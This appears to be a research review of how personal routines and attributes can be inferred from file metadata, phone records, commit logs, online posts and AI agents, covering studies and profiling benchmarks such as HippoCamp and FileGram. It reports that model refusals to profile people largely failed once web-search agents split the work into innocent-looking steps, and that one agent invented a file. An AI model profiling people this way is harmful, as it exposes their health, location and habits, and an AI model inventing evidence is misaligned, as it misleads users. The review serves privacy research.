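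An expert can learn a good deal from a timeline. Beran and colleagues gave five security professionals about an hour to examine 505,742 records from a computer that had suffered a real attack. The professionals could not see file contents. All five found an account that the attacker had broken into and a hidden folder of the attacker's tools. Only one noticed that the attacker had returned that evening to reinstall a malicious program. The test covered only one attack, and the researchers graded the answers against their own reconstruction of it. An attack also leaves unusual traces, such as a folder named with three dots, which are easier to spot than the traces of an ordinary week.

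Some investigators also classify the computer's owner. *Methodology for the Automated Metadata-Based Classification of Incriminating Digital Forensic Artefacts* (Du and Scanlon, 2019) describes earlier work by Grillo and colleagues, who sorted computer users into five types: occasional users, internet chatters, office workers, experienced users and hackers. They used clues such as the user's habits, computer skills and online interests to decide which seized computer to examine first. A wrong classification wastes some of an investigator's time, whereas an assistant may act on its guess.

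#### What misleads them

- **Clocks.** A timestamp is only as good as the clock that produced it. James, Gladyshev and Zhu (2013), in *Signature Based Detection of User Events for Post-Mortem Forensic Analysis*, note that examiners often don't know how someone had set the clock.
- **Moving, copying and syncing.** Dinneen (2017), in *Analysing file management behaviour*, warns that a file's creation time may be the date it moved to a new drive. Syncing a cloud folder to a new laptop could have the same effect on thousands of files at once. For the Windows users in Dinneen's study, the typical age of a file was between about 220 and 370 days, which may partly reflect how recently they had changed computers.
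- **Restored backups and new software.** These can leave files with dates from before they reached the computer, as James and Gladyshev (2014), in *Automated Inference of Past Action Instances in Digital Investigations*, point out.
- **Reading times.** A record of when someone last opened each file would be very revealing, but Windows Vista and Windows 7 stopped updating it on opening by default, to save work. Even where it exists it is ambiguous. Neither timelines nor activity charts can distinguish copying a file from other ways of reading it, according to *detecting data theft using stochastic forensics* (2011).
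- **Forgery.** People can change file times on purpose. A project that ERCIM News' *timestamp patterns in windows forensics* describes detected the changes in every case but one, by looking for combinations of times that normal use does not produce.

The most common problem is that computers change files on their own. James, Gladyshev and Zhu measured this for one simple action, opening Internet Explorer 8 on Windows XP. Of the 122 files and settings whose times were relevant, only six updated every time the browser opened and at no other time. Another 93 updated irregularly, so an examiner who found a new time on one of them could not safely conclude that anyone had opened the browser.

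Not knowing the exact minute of an action is a smaller problem. James and Gladyshev show that the precise moment cannot be recovered, because the computer takes a varying time to update its files. If the delay is never longer than θ, a timestamp of *t* means that the action happened between *t* − θ and *t*. In the browser experiment, θ was one minute, which is precise enough to work out when a person goes to bed, provided that the person, not the computer, caused the change.

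### Daily rhythms on a thousand used drives

*Global analysis of drive file times* (Rowe and Garfinkel, 2010) is the closest thing to a field test of inferring people's routines from their files. Rowe and Garfinkel analysed 1,012 second-hand drives bought in countries including China, Canada, India, Israel and Mexico. A third were memory cards and USB sticks, and most of the rest came from Windows computers. The study used the times of 5,643,824 files, along with details such as file type and folder, but did not examine the files' contents.

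Most of the timestamps were useless for this purpose. Just over half the files belonged to bursts of more than 360 new files in an hour, such as those created by a software installation. Another 433,541 had default dates, like 1 January 1970. The operating system had also rounded two thirds of the access times to the hour. After removing bursts, defaults and rounded times, Rowe and Garfinkel had 591,818 files left, about one in ten.

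Some drives showed clear rhythms. A drive from Mexico showed work from Monday to Friday and on some Saturday mornings, with noticeable lunch breaks. One from Israel had a sharp peak in activity at 19:00. To sort the drives automatically, the researchers calculated three figures for each: its weekday activity compared with its weekend activity, the share of its activity in the daytime (8:00 to 17:00), and the share in the evening (17:00 to midnight). They then assigned each drive to the nearest of a dozen ideal patterns, such as "home user" or "night business user".

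This worked for a minority of drives at best. They put 637 drives, well over half, in a "little-used" group because fewer than 25 usable files remained on each. The method sorted another 370 into 157 businesses, 44 home users and 167 servers, with two drives that fitted nothing. (The published counts cover only 1,007 of the 1,012 drives.)

Some of those labels look doubtful. The method counted 51 users as businesses that worked in the evening and only ten as businesses that kept normal daytime hours. Many of the 51 may have been ordinary people who used a computer after work. Others may have been daytime users with the wrong time zone, because Rowe and Garfinkel gave every drive whose times needed converting the main time zone of the country where they bought it. If they used Toronto's time for all of Canada, a Vancouver office that closed at 17:00 would seem to close at 20:00. Rowe and Garfinkel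 found that some drives matched an ideal pattern better when they shifted the hours by up to four. They acknowledged that the owner might keep unusual hours or the clock might be wrong, and file times alone cannot show which explanation is right.

The paper also does not report comparing its descriptions with what the owners did. It shows that file times have rhythms, but not how often the descriptions were right.

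Unlike Rowe and Garfinkel, an assistant on a working computer can look up the current time zone and can often tell from the folders whether the computer is in a home or an office. But it would still have to discard the bursts and automatic changes, and a language model that only reads a listing may not do so. File times also miss much of what happens on a computer. On 11 of the drives, Rowe and Garfinkel compared file times with the times in the Windows registry, a database of settings. Depending on the drive, between none and 65% of the registry times were within an hour of any change to a file. A person may therefore have spent an evening on video calls even if the file times show little activity.

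### Telephone records and code commits

Telephone metadata is the record of who called whom, when and for how long, without the conversation. In *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata*, Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016) used an Android app to collect records of more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million text messages from 823 volunteers. With a simple automated search of public directories, they matched names to roughly three in ten of a random sample of the phone numbers.

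The researchers then looked for sensitive facts in the call records. One volunteer received a long call from a cardiology group, spoke briefly to a medical laboratory, took short calls from a pharmacy and rang the reporting line for a device that monitors heart rhythm. The researchers inferred an irregular heartbeat and confirmed it from public information. Another volunteer's calls to a gun dealer and a manufacturer pointed to a particular type of rifle, which they also confirmed. These are striking examples chosen by hand, so they do not show how often such guesses are wrong.

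The same reasoning applies fairly well to files. A folder with a cardiology letter, a laboratory bill and a manual for a heart monitor supports the same conclusion, and an assistant can reach it from descriptive names alone. File names may even be more informative than phone numbers, since no directory is needed to understand `cardiology_letter.pdf`. But a folder name can be ambiguous because its owner decides what it means, whereas a phone number belongs to one subscriber. Files can also be a less complete record, since the phone company records every call but a person may never save the letter. And files are more likely to concern someone else, because people often keep documents for their relatives, while a call usually involves the phone's owner.

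Code commits, which are dated entries in a log of changes to a program, reflect people's routines more closely. *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (Claes, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2018) used commit times to study working hours in 86 large open-source projects, which had both paid and volunteer contributors. About two thirds of the developers worked mainly in office hours, identified from the data as 10:00 to 18:00, and did not usually work at night or at weekends. Working hours varied widely between individuals and between projects. On the Firefox web browser, paid developers did more of their work in office hours than volunteers did, so commit times gave a clue to which developers were paid.

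An assistant like Claude Code can read a programmer's commit log directly. For everyone else, the nearest equivalent is a series of files with dates in their names, like the recordings in the invented listing. A commit log keeps every entry, and in the widely used system Git it also records the author's time zone, whereas an ordinary document keeps only the time of its latest change, which a listing often shows without a time zone. Developers make most commits deliberately, though programs make some, and a developer may write code all afternoon and not commit it until midnight.

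The two-thirds figure is also a baseline for judging any claim that an assistant can infer working hours. Someone who guessed "office hours" for every developer in the study, without looking at any timestamps, would have been right about two times in three. An assistant that reads timestamps has to be right more often than that before its guesses are evidence that it learned anything from the timestamps.

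## Experiments on inference from text, and whether people foresee it

The studies of file times and code commits relied on counting. A language model can also interpret what people write, and since 2023 researchers have measured how well models infer personal facts from text. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the content of people's writing, mainly online comments and chats. None of the experiments described here used a file listing.

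### Guessing facts about Reddit users

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments of 520 users of Reddit, a public forum where people usually post under invented names. They asked the models to guess eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, location and place of birth. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about always having to wait for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

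GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). Llama 2 7B, a small model, scored 51%, and the much larger Llama 2 70B scored 66%. Two of the researchers spent 112 hours working out the same facts by hand, work that would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took less than half an hour and cost about $20, or 4 cents a person.

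A program scored each guess by comparing it with the right answer, allowing for small differences in spelling. An age counted as right if it was within five years. When a place or job did not match directly, GPT-4 judged whether the two answers meant the same thing, as with "Austin" and "Austin, Texas, US", and a person checked any that still did not match. A correct but vaguer answer, such as "Ohio" for someone in Cleveland, did not count.

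The main weakness is that the answers used to score GPT-4 were also guesses. The researchers read the comments, wrote down what they could infer and rated how certain they were. They kept 1,066 answers of a possible 4,160 (eight attributes for each of 520 people), so the 85.5% covers only about a quarter of the facts, the ones a careful reader could work out. It doesn't show how often GPT-4 would be wrong if it guessed the rest. A second researcher labelled part of the collection and agreed with the first on 222 of 246 answers. GPT-4 was right on 92.7% of those 222, so some of its apparent errors may have been mistakes in the labels, though answers that two people agree on may also be easier to infer.

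The choice of comments also helped the models. Staab and colleagues took them from 381 Reddit forums where they expected to find personal details, and many of those forums were about a single city or country.

A separate test avoided the problem with the labels by using 1,900 Twitter users whose gender was already on record, half of them women. GPT-4 correctly identified the gender of 90.2% of them, compared with 82.2% of a similar set for the best specialised program in an earlier competition.

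### Longer histories and better labels

Later experiments used much longer records. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) also dropped the fixed list of attributes. Their system, AutoProfiler, has separate agents for planning, fetching posts, extracting personal facts and resolving contradictions. They ran it with GPT-4 on 250 Reddit users with about 857 posts and comments each. It cost a fiftieth as much as human profilers and found an average of 86 facts per user. For example, it took one user's worry about fitting into a Miata, a small sports car, as a hint about height.

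Du and colleagues checked 1,000 of these facts by hand and found no errors among those the system had given a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5. They did not know who the users were, so they presumably checked the facts against the posts, and a plausible but false conclusion could have passed. The system gave 98% of its facts one of those two ratings, so the ratings are little help in picking out doubtful ones.

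*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) had better labels, because its 208 Reddit users had given their age or sex in a tag beside their username. The researchers removed comments that stated either fact directly. Their system, using GPT-4o, got 81% of ages and 88.5% of sexes right, although the scoring was lenient, accepting any compatible age range. The simpler method from Staab and colleagues, which puts a person's whole history into one prompt, did better overall (92% against 85%) but failed for seven users whose histories were too long.

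The newer system's advantage is that it records which comments each guess rests on, typically about 3% of a person's total. To test whether those comments mattered, Khan and colleagues deleted them for 30 users about whom the system had guessed correctly, then ran it again. It still got 73% of the answers right, compared with 88% when they deleted the same number of comments at random. The cited comments did help, but the rest of the history usually held enough clues to reach the same answer.

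*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) has the best labels. The researchers collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who reported their own age group, gender and country. They removed messages in which people openly described themselves, then had Llama 3.3 70B guess all three attributes. Its weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Most of the signal for country and gender was present in the first 5% of a person's history.

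The model's accuracy varied widely between groups. It mistook half of the women for men. It got the country wrong for about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often calling them American or British, and it did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four stereotypes behind many of the guesses: that technical topics suggest a man, technical skill suggests a Westerner, fluent English suggests an American, and modern interests suggest someone young. An assistant would be less likely to infer correct details about a Pakistani woman who writes software than about a young American man, which would give her more privacy but also make the assistant more likely to treat her as someone she is not.

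Models can also read too much into ordinary behaviour. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers people's motives from records of what they do. The paper lists overinterpretation as a limitation, and one participant called the system's conclusions "dramatized". *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measures this kind of error by giving a model three facts about an invented person, usually a job and a hobby or two, and asking for personalised help. Twelve other attributes are left unstated, so the researchers can count the model's claims that go beyond the evidence.

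The accuracy figures above come from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which are much less capable than the best ones available in late 2026. Current assistants can probably infer more from the same text, since stronger models did better in the tests by Staab and colleagues. It is less clear whether they make fewer errors based on stereotypes.

### Agents that search the web

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what a stranger could find out about someone from their name and employer. Their agent, IcebergExplorer, writes search queries, discards unpromising results, reads the remaining pages and adds what it learns to a profile. It then uses the profile to write better queries. It can also replace or delete earlier entries based on newer evidence.

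They tried it on 30 researchers who had agreed to take part, and checked every fact by hand:

| | Facts per person | Accuracy | Time per person | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes | 3% |
| With GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes | 3% |
| With GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes | 30% |
| With Qwen3 | 19 | 78% | 2 minutes | 17% |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes | – |

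A profile made with Gemini cost less than $3 and held about six times as many facts as a human expert's. It had about seven errors, compared with about 21 in a profile made with GPT-4.1 and none in the experts' profiles. Someone who wanted to harass or defraud the person might not mind a few mistakes, but an employer who relied on the profile could treat a candidate unfairly.

Academics leave an unusually large public record, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations. The agent, using GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. One volunteer's posts carried location tags from cafés near work in one city and, at weekends, from a second city. The agent inferred a weekly commute and the location of the family home, and estimated the volunteer's wealth from restaurant visits. The volunteer confirmed all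 this and was shocked. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such inferences succeed.

Refusals offered little protection. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70% of requests to profile someone when it had no web access, but none when it could search and reason. Google's separate research agent, built on the same model, refused every time. Chen and colleagues also added an instruction to IcebergExplorer telling the models to refuse privacy-related tasks. This had no effect except at one stage, where GPT-4o refused about 7% of requests. Each step, such as rating a search result or extracting facts from a page, looks innocent by itself, and a request to find a tax return looks even more innocent.

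An agent searching the web must work out whether two pages concern the same person. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) showed in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that agents can even match pseudonymous accounts to real people with high precision. When an assistant reads files on one person's computer, the owner's identity is usually clear, so the harder task is to decide which files are about the owner.

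Public web pages also differ from personal files in what they contain. Much of what IcebergExplorer found was already stated on university pages, professional profiles and social media, so its high accuracy partly reflects good searching. Files contain things people never meant to publish, such as medical letters and bank statements. But a web agent can compare independent sources, while an assistant with one ambiguous folder may have nothing to check it against.

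### How well people foresee inference

People can only hold back information they know is revealing. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell which information is revealing. PII stands for personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers. They recruited 240 adults in the United States through an online research platform in June and July 2025. More than three quarters of the participants used AI chatbots at least a few times a week.

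Each participant saw four short comments from a set of 32. The comments came from SynthPAI, a collection of invented online posts, and the researchers chose each one because a model could infer from it one of the eight attributes that Staab and colleagues used. For each comment, participants rated how likely a model was to infer each attribute, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The researchers then revealed the answer, asked how concerned the participant would be about including the text in a chat, and had them rewrite it to block the inference.

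A participant scored a point for rating the correct attribute "likely" or "very likely". Participants averaged 48%, compared with the 40% expected from choosing ratings at random. They did best on location and relationship status, which over 60% spotted, and worst on occupation, which only 21% spotted. Frequent chatbot use, age, gender and education made no significant difference.

Some participants had real skill that the average does not show. If everyone had rated at random, about 2.6% would have spotted all four attributes (0.4⁴), and 8% did. But 14% missed all four, close to the 13% expected by chance (0.6⁴). Participants also expected models to infer things that the models could not. For example, many thought that a comment revealing someone's place of birth also revealed where the person lived now.

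Once they knew the answers, 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four comments and 28% were not concerned about any. Concern barely differed between attributes. The comments were invented and about other people, so participants may have been less concerned than they would be about their own.

#### Rewriting the text

Participants' rewrites blocked the inference only 28% of the time. ChatGPT's rewrites blocked it 50% of the time when the researchers gave it the same information and a simple instruction. The researchers also tried Rescriber, a tool that detects personal information and either replaces it with a placeholder or makes it vaguer. Rescriber found something to change in 78% of the comments. In those comments, its placeholders blocked the inference 24% of the time and its vaguer wording 12%. Its developers designed it to remove stated facts, so this did not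 test its main purpose.

The failures show why removing clues is hard. When a participant changed a taxi driver's comment about driving people around to one about giving people rides, the model still inferred the job. ChatGPT prevented the inference by writing "interacting with them" instead. ChatGPT did worse with a comment about a ghost in the Munich Residenz. It replaced the name with "a famous palace" but left in the executed monarch and the ornate halls. A participant hid Munich by changing the palace to a local ghost-story spot and the monarch to a man.

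Wang and colleagues then classified 124 of the participants' rewrites, some of which combined several strategies:

| Strategy | Share of rewrites | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% |
| Leaving words out | 33% | 63% |
| Using more general terms | 19% | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

These success rates are higher than the overall 28% because the researchers tried to include equal numbers of successes and failures. The ranking is therefore more useful than the percentages, though it is uncertain for the last two strategies, which appeared in only about a dozen rewrites each. The most popular strategy clearly did worst. Renaming an "Oncology" folder "Cancer letters" would be a paraphrase, while renaming it "Admin" would use a more general term. "Admin" hides more, but it also makes the folder harder for its owner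 to find.

### What people expect an assistant to know

There appears to be no published survey of what people expect a file-reading assistant to learn about them. The closest studies are about chats, messages and permissions.

In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, 18 people reviewed inferences from their own ChatGPT histories. They were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (an average rating of 1.7 out of 5) than with intrusive ones that didn't (3.2). Fifteen were troubled by how the system could have known something, as well as by what it knew. Twelve objected to inferences from outside their main use of ChatGPT, such as inferences about family matters when they used it for work. People were fairly comfortable with the AI company using an inference to improve conversations (3.8), but much less comfortable with its use by advertisers (2.6) or by outside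 services that act for the user (2.3).

If surprise causes much of the discomfort, assistants that read files may cause more discomfort than chatbots, because people choose what to send in a chat but may have forgotten most of what is on their disk. This is a guess, since Monteiro and colleagues did not study files.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a survey of 203 US adults who imagined training a future personal assistant and chose which data each app could have for tasks such as banking or planning a trip. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the answers, notes that people differed widely and that the same person might share their location with one app but not with another. The survey did not ask what an assistant might infer from the data. Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues did poorly, so a person's choice to share a folder is weak evidence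 that they accept what an assistant could infer from it.

People disagree even when they think about the question directly. In interviews for *AI and My Values* (2026), eight of 20 people said that reading all the private messages on a stranger's device would let them know that person quite well.

### From comments to files

The reasoning in these experiments should also work on file names. Linking a "hook turn" to Melbourne takes the same kind of knowledge as recognising that `P45.pdf` probably belongs to someone who has left a job in Britain, where employers issue that form.

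File names are much terser than comments, but two results suggest that short records can be enough to infer personal details. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few items from the US census records of people born abroad, such as local area, income and citizenship status, and asked it to guess another item. For place of birth, income and sex, it did nearly as well as a program trained on about 100,000 such records. In Zaman and Garimella's study, 212 of the Indian participants also supplied their Google and YouTube histories. Their search queries revealed more than their chats about religion and income, but less about age, education and voting preference. Folder names may be harder to interpret than either kind of record, because people choose them for their own use, while census entries have fixed meanings and queries are written for a search engine to process.

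A file collection is also a longer record than most used in the experiments, and may cover decades. A model therefore has more chances to find a clue, and clues are harder to remove. If the pattern Khan and colleagues found holds for files, deleting the most revealing folder would often leave enough evidence elsewhere for the same inference. But a longer record also contains more outdated information. *StreamProfileBench* (2026), a test of 14 models on posts from more than 7,000 people, found that models tended to keep attributing old traits to people as their interests changed. An assistant with the same tendency might describe its user based on folders from a job they left years ago.

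A disk probably holds much more text written by other people than a comment or chat history does. Such text causes errors even in chats, as when a pasted job advertisement led the system built by Monteiro and colleagues to a wrong inference.

The experiments with self-reported answers scored facts such as age, gender and country, which a passport scan or tax return states outright. They did not score illness, caring responsibilities or weekly schedules, which an assistant would be more likely to have to infer, so their accuracy figures don't apply to a guess that the owner of an "Oncology" folder has cancer.

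## Benchmarks that ask agents to profile a computer's owner

Two benchmarks from April 2026 are closer to what a file-reading assistant does than the experiments on comments and chats are. In HippoCamp, AI agents get a computer full of files and answer questions about its owner. In FileGram, they get records of what someone did with files, such as opening, editing and moving them, and try to recognise that person's way of working. Both benchmarks come from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the company Synvo AI, and share several authors. The main language models tested date from 2025 and were several generations old by December 2026, so the scores probably understate what current assistants can do.

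### Three owners made from real people's files

For *HippoCamp*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 100 computer users and merged the files of some of them to create three fictional owners. Bei Weiwei is a graduate student who makes videos, Adam Turner is a legal executive and Victoria Anne Clarke is a senior financial analyst. Together, their computers hold over 2,000 files (42.4 GB), including documents, photos, videos, voice memos, emails and calendar entries.

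The researchers altered the real owners' files by replacing names with pseudonyms, recreating or inventing the most private material, and adding some public legal and financial documents to Adam's and Victoria's computers. They kept the folder structure and the order of events.

There are 581 questions of two kinds. Factual questions ask for something that the files state or show, such as which of Bei's photos meets the rules for a Japanese visa. Profiling questions ask about the owner's preferences, habits, schedule, past activities or ways of working, and usually require evidence from several files. Three examples show how personal they can be:

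- How does the owner cope with stress? The reference answer is a morning run, except on Wednesdays. The evidence includes a training plan, running logs, diary entries, messages that explain the exception and a photo of running clothes laid out the night before.
- What should the owner do on the afternoon of 14 November 2025, when a networking event clashes with a child's dental appointment? The answer depends on how the owner resolved earlier clashes. Work came first if the other commitment could move and someone else could help, and otherwise family did.
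- What happened on graduation day? The agent has to combine a calendar entry, personal notes, and the times and places of photos.

These questions are much closer to what an assistant might infer about its user than questions about age or gender are. Judging by the published percentages, there are 60 questions, 20 for each owner.

The language model GPT-4o graded the answers without being told which system had produced them. Given the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, it judged whether the two answers meant the same thing and gave a score from 0 to 5. People checked a sample of its judgments, but Yang and colleagues do not report how often the checkers agreed with it.

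These are some of the results, as of April 2026:

| System | Profiling | Facts | Average time per profiling question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent Mode | 48.3% | 62.8% | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 in a terminal | 30.0% | 48.2% | 1 minute |
| Standard retrieval | 26.7% | 30.2% | 5 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash in a terminal | 25.0% | 23.3% | 19 seconds |
| Search-R1 | 5.0% | 25.3% | 12 seconds |

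ChatGPT Agent Mode is a commercial product that searched the files with its own tools. The terminal agents used a small set of commands that the researchers provided. Standard retrieval finds passages that resemble the question and gives them to a model once, while Search-R1 is a model trained to search repeatedly as it reasons. The percentages for facts are averages over the three owners. If every question counts equally, ChatGPT Agent Mode scores 56.8% and GPT-5.2 scores 45.7%.

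With only 60 profiling questions, small differences in score could be due to chance. ChatGPT Agent Mode answered 29 correctly, so its success rate on a larger set of similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 61%. GPT-5.2 answered 18 correctly and standard retrieval answered 16, a difference too small to show which is better.

The selection of participants matters even more. Yang and colleagues accepted only computers where at least two files supported each key personal fact and where schedules and routines could be reconstructed from folders, names or recurring records. The 48.3% therefore shows how often the best agent found a routine that the researchers knew was there, not how many ordinary computers would reveal one.

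Results also varied by owner. ChatGPT Agent Mode answered 55% of profiling questions correctly for both Adam and Victoria, but only 35% for Bei. On facts, it scored 90.3% for Adam and 31.2% for Bei. Yang and colleagues think Bei's scores are lower because her files involve many people in informal settings, while Adam's formal documents make people's roles clear. But about two thirds of Bei's files are images, video or audio, while four fifths of Adam's are documents, so file format could also explain the gap. Three owners are too few to tell which explanation is right.

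### An invented journal and a pet's routine

One profiling question asks what the owner usually does each week for their health. A full answer requires calendar events, running logs, photos, voice memos, notes and emails. Four of the systems failed in different ways:

- Standard retrieval found a Walmart annual report, probably because it contained the word "health", and concluded that there was no relevant evidence.
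- Search-R1 gave general health advice, although the computer contained relevant files.
- GPT-5.2 invented a file called `Health_Journal_2024_Q4.txt` and then reported that it could not open it.
- ChatGPT Agent Mode found real health records but credited a pet's routine to the owner.

The invented file is the easier error to catch, because ordinary software can check whether a file exists. The pet's routine would pass that check because it came from real records on the right computer, and a user who asked for the source would see a genuine document. The error with the pet is the same kind as mistaking a carer for a patient. Yang and colleagues recommend that assistants keep track of which person or animal each file concerns, and check the final answer against specific files. None of the systems they tested had that final check.

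Correct answers can also rest on weak evidence. For each question, the researchers listed the smallest set of files that supports the answer. On profiling questions, ChatGPT Agent Mode retrieved or cited an average of 15.8% of those files, and GPT-5.2 8.3%. Yang and colleagues suspect that some correct answers came from the models' general knowledge. A single file, such as the training plan, may also have been enough for an answer that GPT-4o would accept. The researchers report no score for a model that saw the questions but no files, so readers can't tell how many routines a model could have guessed from what lawyers or students typically do.

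Yang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle in profiling is perception, meaning getting information out of a file after finding it. But the profiling and facts headings appear to be swapped in the table they base this on. Search-R1 scores 5.0% on profiling and 25.3% on facts in the main results, but 22.1% on profiling and 5.0% on facts in this table. The scores of several other systems are reversed in the same way. If the headings are swapped back, ChatGPT Agent Mode's profiling score averages 55.5% across the types of perception that questions require and 33.8% across the types of reasoning. The harder part would then be drawing conclusions about the owner from the information in the files, and better software for reading scans and recordings would not fix that.

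### FileGram and the 17-number fingerprint

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 20 people for *FileGram*, a study of how people work with files. Their work styles differ in six ways: how they read, how much they write, how they arrange folders, how they revise, whether they delete old files, and how much they use images and tables. For example, Chen Wei, a research analyst, reads files in depth, writes long reports and nests folders deeply. Sam Taylor, an operations manager, searches for what they need, writes briefly and keeps everything in one folder.

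An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then played each of the 20 people in 32 tasks, such as tidying a messy folder or writing a quarterly report, producing 640 records containing 20,028 actions. To make the behaviour less uniform, the researchers had the agent depart from its usual style in one respect in five of each person's sessions.

Their memory system, FileGramOS, first reduces each session to 17 numbers. Ordinary software calculates them from the log, without a language model:

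| Aspect | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Reading | Share of searches, share of folder browsing, share of files reopened |
| Writing | Average length of new files, number of new files, total length |
| Folders | Folders created, deepest level, files moved |
| Editing | Number of edits, average lines changed, share of edits under ten lines |
| Deleting | Files deleted, deletions per new file |
| Formats | Structured files such as spreadsheets, table rows, image files |

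Liu and colleagues call this a fingerprint. The system keeps the average and spread of each number across a person's sessions and uses them to describe the person's habits. It also stores descriptions of the files' content and a short summary of each session.

To find unusual sessions, it compares each fingerprint with the person's others:

```
z_k = (f_k − μ_k) / (σ_k + ε)              for each number k, from 1 to 17
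δ   = √[ (z_1 − z̄_1)² + … + (z_17 − z̄_17)² ]
Flag the session if  δ > μ_δ + 1.5 × σ_δ
```

Here f_k is one of the 17 numbers for the session, and μ_k and σ_k are its average and standard deviation (typical spread) across all the person's sessions. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If someone creates two folders per session on average, with a standard deviation of one, a session with five new folders has a z of 3. The second line combines all 17 z values into a single distance, δ, between the session and the centre of a group of similar sessions. The z̄ values are the centre's coordinates. The third line flags any session whose distance is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average distance. If the average distance were 4 and the standard deviation 1, the threshold would be 5.5.

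Because the threshold depends on the person's own sessions, the rule will usually flag something even if they are very consistent. If the distances followed a bell curve, about 7% would exceed the threshold, or roughly two sessions in 32. FileGramOS therefore passes each flagged session to a language model, which labels it as ordinary variation, a real outlier or uncertain.

#### What it could recognise

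Gemini 2.5 Flash answered multiple-choice questions using what FileGramOS had stored. Liu and colleagues also had it answer without any evidence. These are the scores as of April 2026:

| Test | With FileGramOS | No evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 59.6% | 25.4% |
| Find the main difference between two people doing the same task | 80.9% | 36.9% |
| Spot a session that belongs to someone else | 70.2% | 19.0% |
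| Predict how a person will do a new task | 42.1% | 17.4% |
| Work out which habit changed, and in which direction | 37.8% | 20.5% |
| Match one record to one of four people | 35.2% | 25.7% |

The best rival system scored 51.9% overall. FileGramOS's overall score is somewhat inflated because the test on which it did best has the most questions.

The last row is the most relevant to identifying a person. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so a single session helped only a little. The researchers chose alternatives with similar work styles, which made the test harder than telling Chen Wei from Sam Taylor. The system did much better when it could compare a person's sessions, as an assistant could after months on the same computer.

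Performance was worst on recordings of real people's screens. Given the first half of a recording, the systems had to predict what the person would do next, and the best score was 8.5%. Liu and colleagues blame the noise and uneven pace of real recordings. The test was also harder because the systems had to write their own predictions instead of choosing from a list. The behaviour wasn't entirely natural, since volunteers received a description of an invented work style and a video showing how to follow it.

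FileGram provides evidence that actions can reveal more than content does. When Liu and colleagues removed the action counts from FileGramOS, its overall score fell by 11.1 percentage points, compared with 5.5 when they removed the information about content. But an ordinary directory listing doesn't record most of these actions, including searches, reopened files and deletions. It could support rough estimates of about seven of the 17 numbers, such as the count of files, their size and the depth of folders.

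The people were also scripted to have different folder habits, so the results do not conflict with the finding that the shape of real folder trees reveals very little about personality.

None of FileGram's 17 numbers is a time of day or a day of the week, so the benchmark measures how someone works but not when. A developer could easily add the hour of the first edit each day, and the same formula might then flag a morning when someone started unusually late. Liu and colleagues warn that real records of this kind reveal working hours and priorities. They call for informed consent and a right to deletion, and say the benchmark is not intended for monitoring employees.

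### Why developers want assistants to do this

Researchers on these projects think that knowing the user makes an assistant useful. Ge and colleagues, the Microsoft team that generated 1,000 synthetic computers, argue that office work depends on existing files, past decisions and coworkers' feedback. An assistant that ignores them has to ask the user for every detail or produce something generic.

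Liu and colleagues derived their six aspects of work style from a list of things an assistant might do. The assistant could create the folders a user is about to need, write reports at the user's preferred length, help the user resume interrupted work, detect when a request conflicts with past habits, and do a delegated task the way the user would have done it.

Most of these uses require very little private information. An assistant can learn that someone likes short reports without learning that they have cancer. Scheduling is harder. To avoid a clash, the assistant usually needs to know only that a time is taken. But in the dental appointment example, the reason also matters, because a good plan depends on whether someone else can take the child.

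The case for personalisation is therefore strongest for work habits and some facts about commitments, and weaker for a general profile that the assistant builds in case it becomes useful. HippoCamp does not distinguish between the two. It scores whether an agent's profile is correct, and separate tests of discretion are needed to measure whether the agent would keep those facts out of an email to the owner's manager.

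There is also little direct evidence that people benefit from being profiled. Ge and colleagues had agents do about a month's worth of simulated work on each synthetic computer, and each run took over eight hours on average. Lessons from these simulations improved agents' performance on other office tasks. This supports practising on realistic file collections, but the experiment did not test whether inferring private facts about the user improved the work. Neither HippoCamp nor FileGram measured whether real users were more satisfied with an assistant that had profiled them.

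### Newer benchmarks

No newer HippoCamp scores appear to be public. Nanyang Technological University's *HippoCamp* project page ranks only the nine systems from the paper. Some newer benchmarks test related abilities.

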